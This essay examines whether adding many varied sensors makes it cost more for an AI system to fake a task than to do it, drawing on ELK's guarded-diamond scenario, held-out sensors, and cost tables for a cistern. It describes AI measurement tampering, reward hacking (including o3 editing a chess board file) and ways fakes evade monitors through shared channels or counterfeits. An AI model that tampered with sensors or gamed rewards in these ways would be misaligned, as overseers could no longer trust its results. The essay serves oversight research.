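# Does fooling many independent sensors cost as much as doing the task?

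## The argument and its terms

Someone who delegates a task usually relies on evidence to learn how it went. A hospital judges a treatment by blood tests and scans, and a software company judges new code by running tests on it. Overseers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems likewise see an outcome only through sensors. A sensor here is anything that reports on an outcome, such as a camera, a meter, a software test, a laboratory analysis or a judge. A system that needs good reports can get them either by producing the desired outcome or by making the sensors report an outcome that never happened.

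Training alone does little to distinguish doing the task from fooling the sensors. Developers commonly reinforce whatever earned a high score, and a convincing false report earns the same score as a true one. If the false report also takes less effort to produce, training will tend to favour it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described the problem for a system that searches over possible actions, predicts what a camera would show after each, and carries out whichever looks best. Some of the best-looking actions may involve tampering with the camera. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) calls it "measurement tampering" when an AI system manipulates several measurements to create an illusion of good results.

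*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a small experiment of this kind by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model play Stockfish, a chess engine it cannot beat, and told it to win. o3 won no game fairly, and in 88% of its runs it hacked the game environment, for example by editing the file that stored the board.

Systems differ a good deal in how often they reward hack, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted it to capture. The safety firm Gray Swan tests for this. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports December 2026 rates of 0.8% of scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low figure may come from training against cheating or from the model being capable enough to do the tasks honestly with ease, but the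 rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

One argument for optimism is that overseers can add enough sensors that faking the intended outcome is not worthwhile. The cost of doing is the effort, resources and risk of bringing about that outcome. The cost of faking is the effort, resources and risk of the least costly way to make every deployed sensor report the outcome when it has not happened. The claim is that with many varied, independent sensors, the cost of faking is at least as high as the cost of doing.

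### From traces to constraints

In a hypothetical case, a waterworks asks an AI system to fill a cistern with drinking water. The cistern has a floor of four square metres and is two metres deep, so it holds eight cubic metres of water, which weigh eight tonnes.

The argument starts from the traces that events leave. The philosopher David Lewis (1979) gave the classic description in a paper on why later events depend on earlier ones and not the other way round. He imagined President Nixon pressing the nuclear button and a tiny miracle stopping the signal on its way to the rockets. Pressing the button would still leave countless small traces, including a fingerprint, a click on a tape recording, a slightly warmer wire, and light carrying an image of the finger into space. A perfect cover-up would have to remove them all. Lewis thought this would take very many miracles, each at least as large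 as the one that stopped the signal.

Cleland (2002), a philosopher of science, made the same point using the example of a perfect crime. The criminal must erase each trace separately, since sweeping up particles of skin does not remove the footprints, and removing one footprint leaves the others. Cleland's second point, the one that matters for oversight, is that it is also hard to fake an event that never took place, because other traces will typically reveal the fakery.

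Different sensors read different traces. In the cistern, a float shows the water level, a scale under the frame shows the weight, a gauge in the floor shows the pressure, and a meter on the inlet shows how much water has come in. A false reading on any of these has to agree with the rest. Suppose the system stops pumping at one metre and props the float up to two. The scale shows four tonnes where it should show eight, so the system hangs four tonnes of scrap from the frame. The pressure gauge shows about 10 kilopascals where it should show 20. A narrow pipe holding two metres of water above the gauge will correct that reading, because pressure depends on the depth of the water and not the amount. The inlet meter still shows four cubic metres too little.

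Each additional sensor adds a constraint that a fake must satisfy along with all the earlier ones. According to the argument, with enough sensors, the constraints can be met only by eight cubic metres of drinking water or by an apparatus that reproduces every effect the water would have had. Such an apparatus would be a complete simulation, and nobody would build one to avoid supplying the water.

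### Identity, cost and increment

That conclusion combines three claims that need separate support. The identity claim is that only the real outcome, or a complete simulation of it, could satisfy every possible observation. The cost claim is that once enough independent sensors are in place, faking the task costs at least as much as doing it. The more modest increment claim is that each added independent sensor raises the cost of faking.

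A little notation shows how they relate. Let F(n) be the set of all states of the world in which the outcome is absent and yet all n deployed sensors give the readings that go with it. Tampered sensors count as part of the state. If c(w) is the cost of bringing about state w, then

cost of faking with n sensors = the minimum of c(w) over all w in F(n).

Unless installing it opens a fresh weakness, a new sensor can remove states from F(n) but cannot add any, so the cost of faking never falls as sensors accumulate. The cost rises only if the new sensor rules out all of the lowest-cost fakes. If one survives, the cost stays the same and the increment claim fails for that sensor.

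The identity claim concerns what remains after every possible observation, while the cost claim concerns F(n) for the sensors actually installed. Even if only a complete simulation could survive all possible observations, F(15) may still contain a very cheap fake. The identity claim does not establish how quickly adding sensors eliminates cheap fakes, or what a complete simulation would cost. Accepting it therefore gives no reason yet to accept the cost claim.

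Lewis wrote that most traces are so minute, dispersed or complicated that "no human detective could ever read them". A theory of time requires only that the traces exist, but an overseer also needs someone to read them. Turner's *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* raises a related objection to Cleland, that the traces may determine what happened even when the evidence investigators can get does not.

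The identity claim is also false if taken strictly. Elga's *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* describes Gretta, who cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00. At 8:05 there is a cooked egg, Gretta remembers cracking it, and a neighbour has the scene on videotape. Changing the positions of a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 and running the laws of physics backwards gives a past in which Gretta never cracked an egg, so all these traces are present but misleading. In that past, the egg formed in the pan as a puddle of rotten slime and grew fresher over time, through what would look like finely tuned coordination among vast numbers of particles.

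Elga's example shows that an event's traces could exist without the event, but a cheat can't use it because nobody can arrange such a conspiracy. The cost claim could therefore hold even though the strict identity claim fails, as long as the remaining fakes take a lot of resources to produce.

### Two kinds of independence

The word "independent" is also ambiguous. It can mean that one sensor's mistake does not make another's more likely (independent errors), or that no single act can falsify two sensors at once (separate points of attack).

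In one arrangement, the cistern has two level gauges from different makers that work on different principles. Each is wrong on one day in a hundred, for reasons unrelated to the other, so both are wrong together on about one day in ten thousand. But both send their readings down the same cable, which is reliable until someone interferes with it. A single act at the cable can therefore falsify both readings, even though the gauges' errors are independent.

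In another arrangement, the two gauges are the same model from the same factory. Each has its own locked housing and its own line to the office, so a saboteur has to break in twice. But both read high in frost, so their errors are linked even though their points of attack are separate. On a freezing morning they show the same wrong level, and the second reading adds almost no information to the first.

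Independent errors protect against bad luck, but not against an agent that searches for a way to fool the gauges. Shared errors let such an agent fake the result without tampering, because it can wait for frost to make the gauges err together. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) finds the same weakness in attempts to judge an AI system's safety from many pieces of research. Combining the pieces would be straightforward if they were independent, but the research agents share weights, training processes and data, and human researchers share biases. A combined assessment that gets these correlations wrong could be catastrophically flawed even if no single piece of evidence is.

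### Where a fake can enter

A fake can enter at the object, at each sensor, or in a common channel.

A fake at the object, called a counterfeit, is a false object or state placed where the sensors measure, so that they work correctly but give misleading readings. Untreated river water in the cistern is a counterfeit because it lifts the float, loads the scale and passes through the inlet meter exactly as drinking water would.

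A fake at the sensors interferes with each instrument separately, as with the propped float and the scrap iron. The argument for optimism is about this sort of fake, because the work of faking grows with the number of instruments.

A common channel is a shared part through which several sensors' reports pass, such as a cable, a database or a human reader. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an extreme version. If a sensor reading is just whatever ends up in a dataset in some datacentre, a successful AI rebellion could erase everything the sensors had recorded. The reward calculation is also a common channel. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguishes interference with sensors or data collection from "reward tampering", in which the system modifies its reward function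 or the process that calculates rewards. A system that can tamper with its reward may leave all its sensors alone.

Adding sensors can change where a fake is introduced. In the comments on John Wentworth's *some hacky elk ideas*, a post about cameras that guard a diamond, one reader pointed out that a screen placed far from two neighbouring cameras fools both, even if the culprit cared about only one. Another added that it would make sense to spoof a single camera, but with a whole grid the easiest approach would probably be to fool them all with something like a counterfeit diamond.

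### What the cheapest fake costs

Some prices, also invented, show how much the entry point matters. Suppose the honest job, buying and pumping the drinking water, costs 100 and falsifying one reading costs 7. Falsifying fourteen readings then costs 98, and falsifying fifteen costs 105. If falsifying readings one at a time were the only way to cheat, fifteen sensors would be enough to make the honest job cheaper than cheating.

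Now suppose that all the sensors write to one recorder, which costs 20 to falsify, and that filling the cistern with river water costs 30. A cheat will take the cheapest of the three routes.

| Sensors | Readings one by one | Shared recorder | Counterfeit | Cheapest fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 20 | 30 | 7 |
| 2 | 14 | 20 | 30 | 14 |
| 3 | 21 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 15 | 105 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
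| 50 | 350 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

The third sensor raises the cost of faking from 14 to 20, and later sensors don't raise it further. Even if the waterworks installed fifty, faking the job would still cost only a fifth as much as doing it.

Money spent on the recorder raises the cost of cheating more. If the waterworks secures the recorder so that nobody can falsify it, the cheapest way to fool fifteen sensors is to use river water, at 30. Adding floats and scales will not raise that cost, because river water gives the right reading on all of them. Adding a probe that reacts to impurities raises it to 37, because the cheat must also falsify the probe. With ten such probes among the fifteen sensors, the fake costs 30 + 70 = 100, the same as the honest job. This assumes that the cheat has to fool each probe separately. A cheap additive that fooled all ten would lower the cost again.

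Three replies to the argument follow from cases like this one. First, real sensors are correlated, as researchers have measured in panels of AI judges, so one flaw or act can defeat many of them together. Second, they are coarse, meaning that they give the same reading for many different states of the world, and a fake has to match only the reading. Third, they are few compared with the outcome's degrees of freedom, the number of quantities needed to describe it completely.

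None of these replies shows that faking is easier in a given case, because that also depends on how hard the task is. ARC also states the danger conditionally. It arises if tampering with sensors is easier than achieving the goal, and one of ARC's proposals is to harden the sensors until tampering is harder. The comparison can also change as agents improve, since a more capable agent may find both routes easier. In the example of fifteen sensors with no shared recorder and no counterfeit, an agent that can do the job for 50 and falsify a reading for 3 would spend 45 to falsify all fifteen, so sensors that were sufficient against a weaker agent no longer are. Greater skill can also favor doing the task. An agent that can fill the cistern honestly for 10 gains nothing by falsifying two readings at 7 each, or by breaking into an unguarded recorder for 20.

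## A guarded diamond in AI alignment theory

Much of the theoretical debate about added sensors concerns an imaginary vault with a diamond in it. The vault comes from a December 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues that set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or how to train an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including things its overseers cannot see.

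### The vault and its extra cameras

The building is full of sensors and actuators (locks, motors and other devices that act on the room). The right combinations of actions can stop very sophisticated robberies, but they are too complicated for the owner to find. So the owner lets an AI control the actuators and watches the diamond through a camera.

As described earlier, the AI has a predictor that forecasts the footage that would follow each candidate sequence of actions, and a planner that carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best. People rate a sample of forecast videos, and the developers train a model to imitate their ratings so that the planner can score any forecast.

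This lets the owner benefit from plans that no human could follow, but a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can score as well as one that keeps the diamond safe.

The obvious remedy is to add more sensors. Christiano and colleagues considered cameras that watch one another, so that it is hard to tamper with all of them at once, and human raters who look more closely for signs of trouble. They also treated a person who visits the vault and writes a report as a kind of sensor. In their worst case, the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

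ARC thought it sensible to install many independent sensors but declined to rely on them. Sensors might stop working against a sophisticated enough system with complex enough plans, and ARC wants training methods that keep working however capable the system becomes. ARC also objected that an owner who has to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is in a dangerous and unstable position, even while the sensors work.

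Neither reason implies that faking takes little effort. Under the first, the sensors may still be good enough in practice. ARC sets that possibility aside because a method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after the systems gain that ability, with little warning and little time to develop a replacement.

### The forecasts a faker needs

ARC would rather get answers from the predictor. Suppose a thief is going to cover the camera with a picture of the diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will not change. Unless the forecast was right only by luck, the predictor's calculation must have included the picture. ARC proposes to train a "reporter", an addition to the predictor that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

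The predictor's calculation also reduces the work the planner must do to fake the readings. Part of the appeal of having many sensors is that a cheat must make more readings agree with one another. In the cistern, someone had to work out that the scale needed four more tonnes and the pressure gauge needed a narrow pipe. In the vault, the predictor forecasts what the sensors would show under each candidate plan, and any plan whose readings clash gets a poor rating. The planner can therefore arrive at a consistent fake without trying to design one.

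Extra sensors add little to the work of forecasting. ARC pictures the predictor as first inferring what is going on in the room and then extracting a video from that. Suppose the inference takes 1,000 units of computation and each sensor's reading takes 1 more. Forecasting one camera then takes 1,001 units and forecasting fifty sensors takes 1,050, less than 5% more. Real systems won't divide so neatly, but the computation needed to infer what is going on need not grow with the number of sensors.

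Extra sensors can still increase the work needed to carry out a fake. Someone or something has to cover each lens or put weight on each scale, even if the planner already has the correct readings. More sensors also leave fewer fakes that pass, so the planner may have to search longer to find one.

A commenter in the online discussion of ARC's report argued instead that fooling an overseer is hard because the AI must model the overseer's whole chain of inference. The commenter imagined a separate program that turns sensor data into written descriptions for people to rate. To cheat, the AI would have to predict which sensor states its actions would cause, how the program would describe them, and how a person would rate the description. Modelling the person alone would not be enough, because people can't judge raw sensor data directly.

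This objection is weaker against the vault's planner than against a cheat who starts with none of those models, because the planner starts with most of them. Its predictor supplies the readings, and the model trained on human ratings supplies the verdict. The planner also has to run honest plans through the same chain to score them, so a longer chain adds computation to planning without making dishonest plans need more of it than honest ones. The objection would be stronger if the overseer hid part of the chain from the planner, which is the idea behind a proposal by John Wentworth discussed below.

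### Making tampering harder than guarding

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, returned to sensors in his later ARC essay on telling different mechanisms apart. ARC mainly hopes to look inside the predictor and tell whether footage shows a diamond because the diamond is there or because somebody designed the footage to show one. Christiano gave roughly a 20% chance that some general version of this idea is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He was most worried by an analogy with a test for prime numbers that a few composite numbers also pass. If the idea fails, one fallback is to make the sensors so secure that tampering with them is harder than doing the task.

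The owner would deploy many redundant sensors, study how an attacker could compromise them, and have testers try to do it (red-teaming). Christiano found it hard to imagine a human rebellion in the modern world succeeding without leaving a trace.

Christiano also expected the defenders to have help from other AI systems, which can design sensors and look for weaknesses in them. The contest then pits AI systems that plan with opaque predictors against all the remaining AI systems and the people they assist, rather than pitting people alone against a more capable machine. Training the helpers raises its own problems, but he saw many promising options that researchers had not explored thoroughly.

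The overseers' job may also be easier than it sounds. They only need to decide whether a particular record of actions and observations could be the result of tampering, which is a narrower problem than reliably detecting an AI takeover. They can also apply a very conservative standard and reject a plan if anything in the record is odd in a way that could have been avoided. This makes a fake harder to produce, because it has to be free of suspicious details as well as consistent. However, the same standard will also reject some good plans from honest systems because they happen to look strange.

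In many of the most alarming plans, the AI builds a separate agent to tamper with the sensors. Overseers can watch for the AI building such agents, and they can likewise delegate the defense of the sensors to friendly systems.

Christiano still had two large fears. The first was that what counts as a reading is ambiguous. If the predictor has learned to forecast whatever ends up in a dataset, as in the AI rebellion example mentioned earlier, protecting the cameras does not stop a plan that rewrites the data. He expected deeper ambiguities of this sort and did not want safety to depend on how a predictor happens to resolve them.

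Christiano's other fear is that if hardening alone prevents tampering, the most capable AI systems in the world are, in a strong sense, looking for ways to tamper, and they fail only because the defender has more physical power. A mistaken assumption or an outside shock could reverse that advantage. He allowed that careful analysis of the actual risks might ease this worry, but he didn't find the direction appealing.

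Hardening can also hide how close the difficulty of fooling the sensors is to the difficulty of doing the task. An owner who repairs each weakness they find may get good service for a long time, but they see only the failures that the current sensors can catch. Christiano warned that this period of good service could end abruptly and catastrophically, with the AI disempowering humanity.

Christiano also considered the more modest goal of hardening the sensors until nothing can tamper with them without "trying". A planner that generated actions at random would almost never fool well-protected sensors, so successful tampering would require a process that specifically proposes tampering plans. Such a process might have to distinguish tampering from guarding, and if it does, overseers could look for that distinction inside the AI. He thought the main obstacle was that a process might propose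 plans that succeed without ever making the distinction.

### Ways in which more sensors could fail

In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano answered several people who had suggested using additional sensors to train an honest reporter. His answers rest on the difference between two reporters described in the original report. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after seeing the footage. The two give identical answers in training, where people can see what happened and label it correctly, but their answers differ when a plan is good enough to fool people.

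Suppose the owner installs extra cameras, microphones and seismographs and shows their readings to the people who label the training answers, but doesn't ask the predictor to forecast those readings. The labelers will catch some tampering that the main camera misses. Christiano worries that training will just produce a better human simulator, one that forecasts all the readings and reports what a person would conclude from them. This may not take much more computation than simulating a person who sees one camera.

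Keeping the extra sensors secret may not help much. The AI might notice them, or infer their likely positions from records of the owner's past actions. Even if it only suspects that a sensor exists, it can forecast what the sensor would show and assume that a person will see it. Someone who had proposed extra sensors replied that the owner controls the AI's data. A system trained only on data from before the sensors existed, with the owner's own activities left out, would be unlikely to account for those particular sensors. How much harder secrecy makes faking then depends on how much information leaks, which will vary between installations.

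Another suggestion was to train the predictor on randomly installed sensors, so that it could forecast any sensor's reading from a written description. People could then get predicted readings from thousands of sensors without building them. But a predictor that models its own situation may account for the fact that these sensors don't exist. It might then forecast what the dataset would contain if someone had entered a false description, which would not help anyone looking for the diamond.

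In Christiano's most extreme case, tiny machines take apart the objects in the room and replace them with copies that look the same from outside. These machines could fake the expected result of almost any experiment. If someone broke an egg, they would produce the sound of cracking and make a yolk.

This case weakens the argument for optimism less than it may seem to. It shows that a fake could survive every sensor, but the fake is close to the complete simulation that the identity claim already allows for, and Christiano did not say that it would take less effort than guarding a diamond. The AI would also have to hide the construction of a fake on this scale, which adds to the effort. One reader replied that some sufficiently small sensor should detect the machines before they were all active. Christiano had already noted that the scenario is a problem only if people can find nothing suspicious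 in the actions that create the army of machines.

He thought it more realistic that the AI would look for sensors and tamper with each one it found. Faking then takes more work with every added sensor, in line with the argument for optimism. But this also undermines the idea of consulting imaginary sensors, because if an imaginary sensor had been real, the AI would have found and tampered with it too. A correct forecast of its reading may therefore be a forecast of the faked reading.

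Owners could also investigate afterward, for example by having another AI explain how to build an X-ray machine that would show whether the room is empty. This fails if the original AI has already compromised the instruments that would record the result. The experiment might also involve tampering that creates evidence of a problem that didn't exist. To distinguish existing tampering from tampering by the experiment, an owner might treat a room as suspicious only when a short series of steps exposes something wrong, assuming that tampering from scratch takes longer.

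Christiano gave a hypothetical rule under which this would not work. If an AI spends 10N + 100 steps on tampering, undoing the tampering, and so exposing it, takes N steps. A simple attempt of 200 steps takes 10 to expose, so the owner catches it easily. An attempt of 3,100 steps takes 300 to expose, which is more than a simple attempt takes to carry out from scratch, so the most thoroughly corrupted room would look no more suspicious than an untouched one.

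These are worst-case possibilities. Christiano wrote that he was claiming only that such failures are possible, not estimating their probability, and that the hopes behind the proposals might hold up in practice. ARC considers worst cases because of how it does research. One researcher proposes a training strategy, and another looks for any conceivable situation that would defeat it. If the second finds a single coherent story of failure, the first must try again. The tiny machines and the 3,100 steps come from this exchange.

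When Christiano commented on likelihood, he was often more hopeful. In the essay for ARC, he called it very plausible that a team of people and AI systems could harden sensors against manipulation, though he thought this would need further empirical assumptions. He also wrote that even in fairly pessimistic worlds, the problem might stay manageable for a long time, perhaps until systems were well beyond human ability.

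### A proof about evaluators

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this discussion into a theorem. They describe an AI's surroundings as a set of variables that influence one another. Developers can observe some of these variables, while the others are latent, or hidden. Training feedback can depend only on what the developers observe. An agent is honest if it reports the value it considers most probable, and robustly capable if it chooses the best available policy however conditions change. Their counterpart to ARC's human simulator is the "evaluation simulator", which answers with whatever the evaluator, either a person or an automated check, would believe.

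Training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent under two conditions. The first is that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one in at least one situation outside it. The second is that the training method does not favor one agent over another when both are equally capable on the training situations. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that an agent can learn, the result is worse, because every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator.

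A new sensor turns a latent variable into an observable one. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. After that, astronomers could check answers about Neptune directly. In the same way, extra sensors in the vault let developers reward correct answers to more questions. But the theorem still applies unless the sensors leave no situation in which the evaluator would be wrong, and Friedl and colleagues consider it unlikely that every fact of interest will ever be directly observable.

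The theorem shows that a bad outcome is possible, but it doesn't give the probability of that outcome or compare the difficulty of faking the task with the difficulty of doing it. The argument for optimism could also still hold, because the theorem assumes indifference. If simulating an evaluator with fifty varied sensors were much harder to learn than honest reporting, a training method that favoured simpler solutions would not be indifferent, and the theorem would not apply to it. Christiano suggests that predicting all the readings may be only a little harder than predicting one, which is a reason to doubt that sensors create such a gap. Neither the theorem nor his counterexample measures the size of the gap.

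### Sensors that do not affect the score

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed in *some hacky elk ideas* using held-out sensors instead of a reporter. These sensors only check plans and play no part in rewarding or choosing them.

The planner chooses its plan by the rule

A* = argmax_A E[ u(Obs_{>n}) | do(A), Obs_{≤n} ]

Here A is a candidate plan. Obs_{≤n} stands for the scored sensors' readings before the plan begins, and Obs_{>n} for their readings afterwards. The function u measures how good the later readings look, and E is the average value of u that the predictor expects if the vault carries out plan A. The planner selects A*, the plan with the highest average.

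The rule does not include the held-out readings. Suppose one plan covers only the scored cameras with pictures of a diamond, and another covers every camera in the room. Both plans get the same score, so the planner gains nothing by covering the held-out cameras. If covering them uses any resource that could make the scored readings look better or more reliable, the planner will leave them uncovered.

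The predictor covers the held-out sensors, although the planner's score does not. Before the vault acts, the overseer can compare the predicted readings of the scored and held-out sensors. If the scored cameras are predicted to show a diamond and a held-out camera is predicted to show an empty pedestal, the plan involves tampering, and the overseer can reject it. This check doesn't depend on hiding the held-out sensors from the AI, so Christiano's worry that an AI could infer their presence has less force here than it does against a reporter.

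It is also a different way of using sensors from the one behind the claim that fooling them takes as much effort as doing the task. The check could work even if fooling every sensor in the room were easy, because the planner has no reason to spend even a little effort on something that does not improve its score.

But a planner can fool a held-out sensor by accident, as the two readers' earlier comments about a distant screen and a grid of cameras show. Suppose, for illustration, that covering one camera costs 2 and making a convincing counterfeit diamond costs 10. With three scored cameras, covering them all costs 6, so the planner covers them, and a held-out camera shows the empty pedestal. With six, covering them all would cost 12, so the planner makes the counterfeit instead, and the held-out camera shows a diamond too. The extra cameras raise the cost of faking from 6 to 10, but they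 also make the held-out camera useless.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a robber using the same trick. The robber notes how the diamond looks and makes an object that reflects light in essentially the same way. The image stays the same, but now because the robber copied the diamond's appearance rather than because the same atoms stayed in place.

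One of the readers concluded that Wentworth's check would work best if the owner held out whole kinds of data, chosen so that faking them is unrelated to faking the rest. A held-out camera adds little to a grid of cameras, but a held-out probe that measures how fast the stone conducts heat would expose a glass copy, because glass conducts heat far less well than diamond. The planner would have no reason to do extra work to make a copy that also passed the heat test, though its copy could still pass if the only one good enough to fool the cameras happened to pass the heat test too.

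### What happens when the check fails a design

The owner can learn from the check that a plan should be rejected, but not what to do next. A reader of Wentworth's post argued that the check works only once. An owner who sees a mismatch, changes the design and tries again is selecting for designs that produce no mismatch, which can include designs that fool the held-out sensor too. The reader called the proposal a way of learning that you have failed to solve the problem, and Wentworth agreed.

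Another reader thought "once" was too strict because the evidence should weaken gradually. Each failure shows that designs of this kind tend to tamper, so a pass after many failures is more likely to come from a system that has fooled all the sensors. But if the held-out sensors differ from the scored ones, are hard to fool and leak little information, a pass could remain good evidence for several rounds. The first reader accepted this reasoning but feared that a team planning on several rounds would mislead itself by running too many.

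MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, gives a numerical example of a similar case. A developer has a list of ideas for training an AI, 10% of which produce an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what the developer intends. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones. Every misaligned AI that fails the test needs only a small adjustment to pass.

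If the developer makes passing the test part of training, the training will probably make only the small adjustment needed to pass, and the chance that the AI is aligned will stay near 10%. If the developer saves the test until the end, discards any AI that fails and starts again with another randomly chosen idea, an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Out of 100 AIs, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones would pass.

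The 50% figure assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. *When is it Better to Train on the Alignment Proxy?*, a 2025 reply, disputes this because the ideas come from the same community, perhaps from the same people, and depend on the same unknown facts about how hard alignment is. Each failure should therefore lower confidence in the next AI that passes.

For example, suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, so that 19% of ideas work, or very hard, so that 1% do. The average is still 10%, and an AI that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. That chance falls to about 38% if five AIs have failed before one passes, and to about 25% after ten failures. This supports the reader who expected a gradual decline, but it assumes the developer keeps picking ideas at random. The decline could be faster if the developer uses the test results to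 guide each redesign.

According to the reply, training on a test can also be better than holding it back. Training on a test makes it less informative, but may increase the share of AIs that are aligned. If training on MacDermott's test made it worthless but raised that share from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than with the 50% achieved by holding it back. In the vault, a scored sensor can make cheating difficult enough that the planner chooses to guard the diamond honestly, while a held-out sensor can reveal that the planner has cheated. Holding out a sensor that would otherwise be scored therefore improves the chance of detecting cheating but weakens the incentive to guard honestly.

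*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) discusses the same choice for language models, where a monitor may read a model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought". The paper favours training on some checks and saving others for evaluation. Whether a check took part in training is a matter of degree, because a held-out check that fails in the same cases as the training checks is nearly as compromised as they are. The held-out camera beside the grid has this weakness, even though it never affected a score.

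### A thief from outside

Wentworth's planner leaves the held-out sensors alone because it gains nothing by fooling them. But a thief who wants the theft to go unnoticed has a reason to fool every sensor in the building. Against such a thief, holding sensors out adds no protection, and security depends on how much effort it takes to fool them.

Wentworth's answer in *some hacky elk ideas* depends on what the thief knows. Suppose the diamond has a tiny flaw that the thief has never seen. The picture in front of the camera will presumably lack the flaw, and a comparison with earlier footage will reveal the theft. The earlier footage serves as a held-out sensor. The comparison fails if the thief put the picture up before the recording began, because then there is no footage of the real diamond.

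A thief with access to the AI is harder to deal with. The thief can run the predictor, see what it forecasts and do something else, or find out whether the reporter predicts a theft and do the opposite. Wentworth concluded that the problem may be unsolvable in this case, even in principle, and proposed assuming that thieves have no such access.

The remaining case is a thief who cannot run the AI but can examine the diamond closely, perhaps even using the real stone to generate the false footage. The forecast readings are then identical whether or not the theft takes place. Wentworth had no solution but expected one to exist, because the vault's own actions still carry information about whether the thief succeeds. He added that the predictor may never calculate whether the diamond is gone, because it can forecast the readings correctly without doing so. If so, trying to extract the answer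 from the predictor would not help, and ARC's starting assumption would fail in this case. One reader disagreed, arguing that some earlier reading must have led the predictor to predict tampering, and that it had therefore detected signs people don't know to look for.

One reader of Christiano's essay on hardening extended the idea of a hidden flaw by proposing a small security tag inside the diamond, with a secret key that a thief cannot read off its surface. A laser would send the tag challenges continuously, and a high-speed camera would record its answers, which prove that the tag holds the key without revealing it. To fake the footage, a thief would have to extract the key, or move the tag into a replica or into the equipment that fakes the footage, between two frames. The tag would add little to the effort of guarding the diamond and a great deal to the effort of faking it.

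A reply in the same discussion granted that such hardware, built to destroy its key at the first sign of trouble, might resist even attackers far more capable than people. The weak point would be the tagging, because other sensors would still have to detect the trouble before the hardware could destroy the key. The reader who proposed the tag also doubted how far the idea would extend, since most of the outcomes people would want an AI to bring about are not single objects that can carry a key, as a diamond can.

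## A brain in a vat and the cost of simulation

Part of the argument for optimism is that a consistent fake requires simulating the world it misreports. In philosophers' standard example of a fake on that scale, scientists remove a sleeping person's brain, keep it alive in a vat, and stimulate its nerves so that the person seems to wake up in an ordinary world. The person's senses are the sensors, and the scientists have to keep them all consistent with a simulated world.

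The brain in a vat is a modern version of the evil demon that René Descartes imagined in 1641, which tries to deceive him about everything. Philosophers mostly use the example to ask what anyone can know about the outside world, and for that question the deception only has to be possible in principle. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett pointed out that a stainless-steel ladder to the moon is also possible in principle, and asked how much work the deception would take.

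### Too many answers to prepare

Dennett's scientists begin with a passive victim. They pipe in music, the inner-ear signals of someone lying down, warmth on the belly and the tingle of sand against the back. To the victim, it seems like being on a beach, blind and paralysed. In 1991, Dennett thought this might already be feasible. Because the victim can do nothing, one prepared stream of signals is enough.

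The simulation becomes difficult when the scientists let the person wiggle a finger in the sand. How the sand feels depends on how the finger moves, so the scientists must either calculate each sensation as the movement happens or prepare a response to every movement the person might make. Dennett thought that the calculation would be too much for even the fastest computer, and that the number of prepared responses would grow too large to store, which computer scientists call a combinatorial explosion.

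Suppose the finger can move in 10 ways at each of 20 moments. The first movement needs 10 prepared responses. The second needs 100, because the sand still bears the marks of the first. The total for all 20 is

10 + 10² + … + 10²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰

Scientists who recorded a billion responses a second would finish in about 3,500 years, and allowing a twenty-first movement would make the job ten times as long. But the person makes only 20 movements and feels only 20 of the responses, so almost all the work goes into responses that nobody feels.

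Dennett concluded that we are not brains in vats, but he described easier ways to deceive someone. The builders of a flight simulator put the pilot in a real cockpit and move it with hydraulic lifters, so they don't have to calculate every force on the pilot's body. Someone who hefts, scratches, rings and tastes a suspicious coin takes in more information in a second or two, by Dennett's reckoning, than a supercomputer of the time could organise in a year. Producing all those sensations by stimulating nerves was beyond any technology he could foresee, but he called making a counterfeit coin "child's play".

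The counterfeit coin needs no calculation because its metal already has a weight, a ring and a taste. It passes any test on which its metal behaves like the real coin's, and fails the others. Dennett's case therefore supports the view that simulating an object signal by signal takes a lot of computation, but not that faking one does. He recommended using an actor in a gorilla suit to convince someone that they were in a cage with a gorilla.

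### Supplying only what someone observes

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2003) described a way to avoid preparing all those answers. He argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations like ours reach technological maturity, almost no mature civilisations run many simulations of people like their ancestors, or we almost certainly live in such a simulation. The argument depends on mature civilisations having enough computing power to run these simulations, so Bostrom estimated how much they would need.

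He accepted that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is infeasible without radically new physics. But the simulator only has to keep the simulated people from noticing irregularities. It can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in a highly compressed form. When somebody looks through an electron microscope, it can make up a suitable image, because the viewer usually has no way to check that image against the rest of the microscopic world. In the example of the finger, such a simulator would produce only the 20 responses that the person feels.

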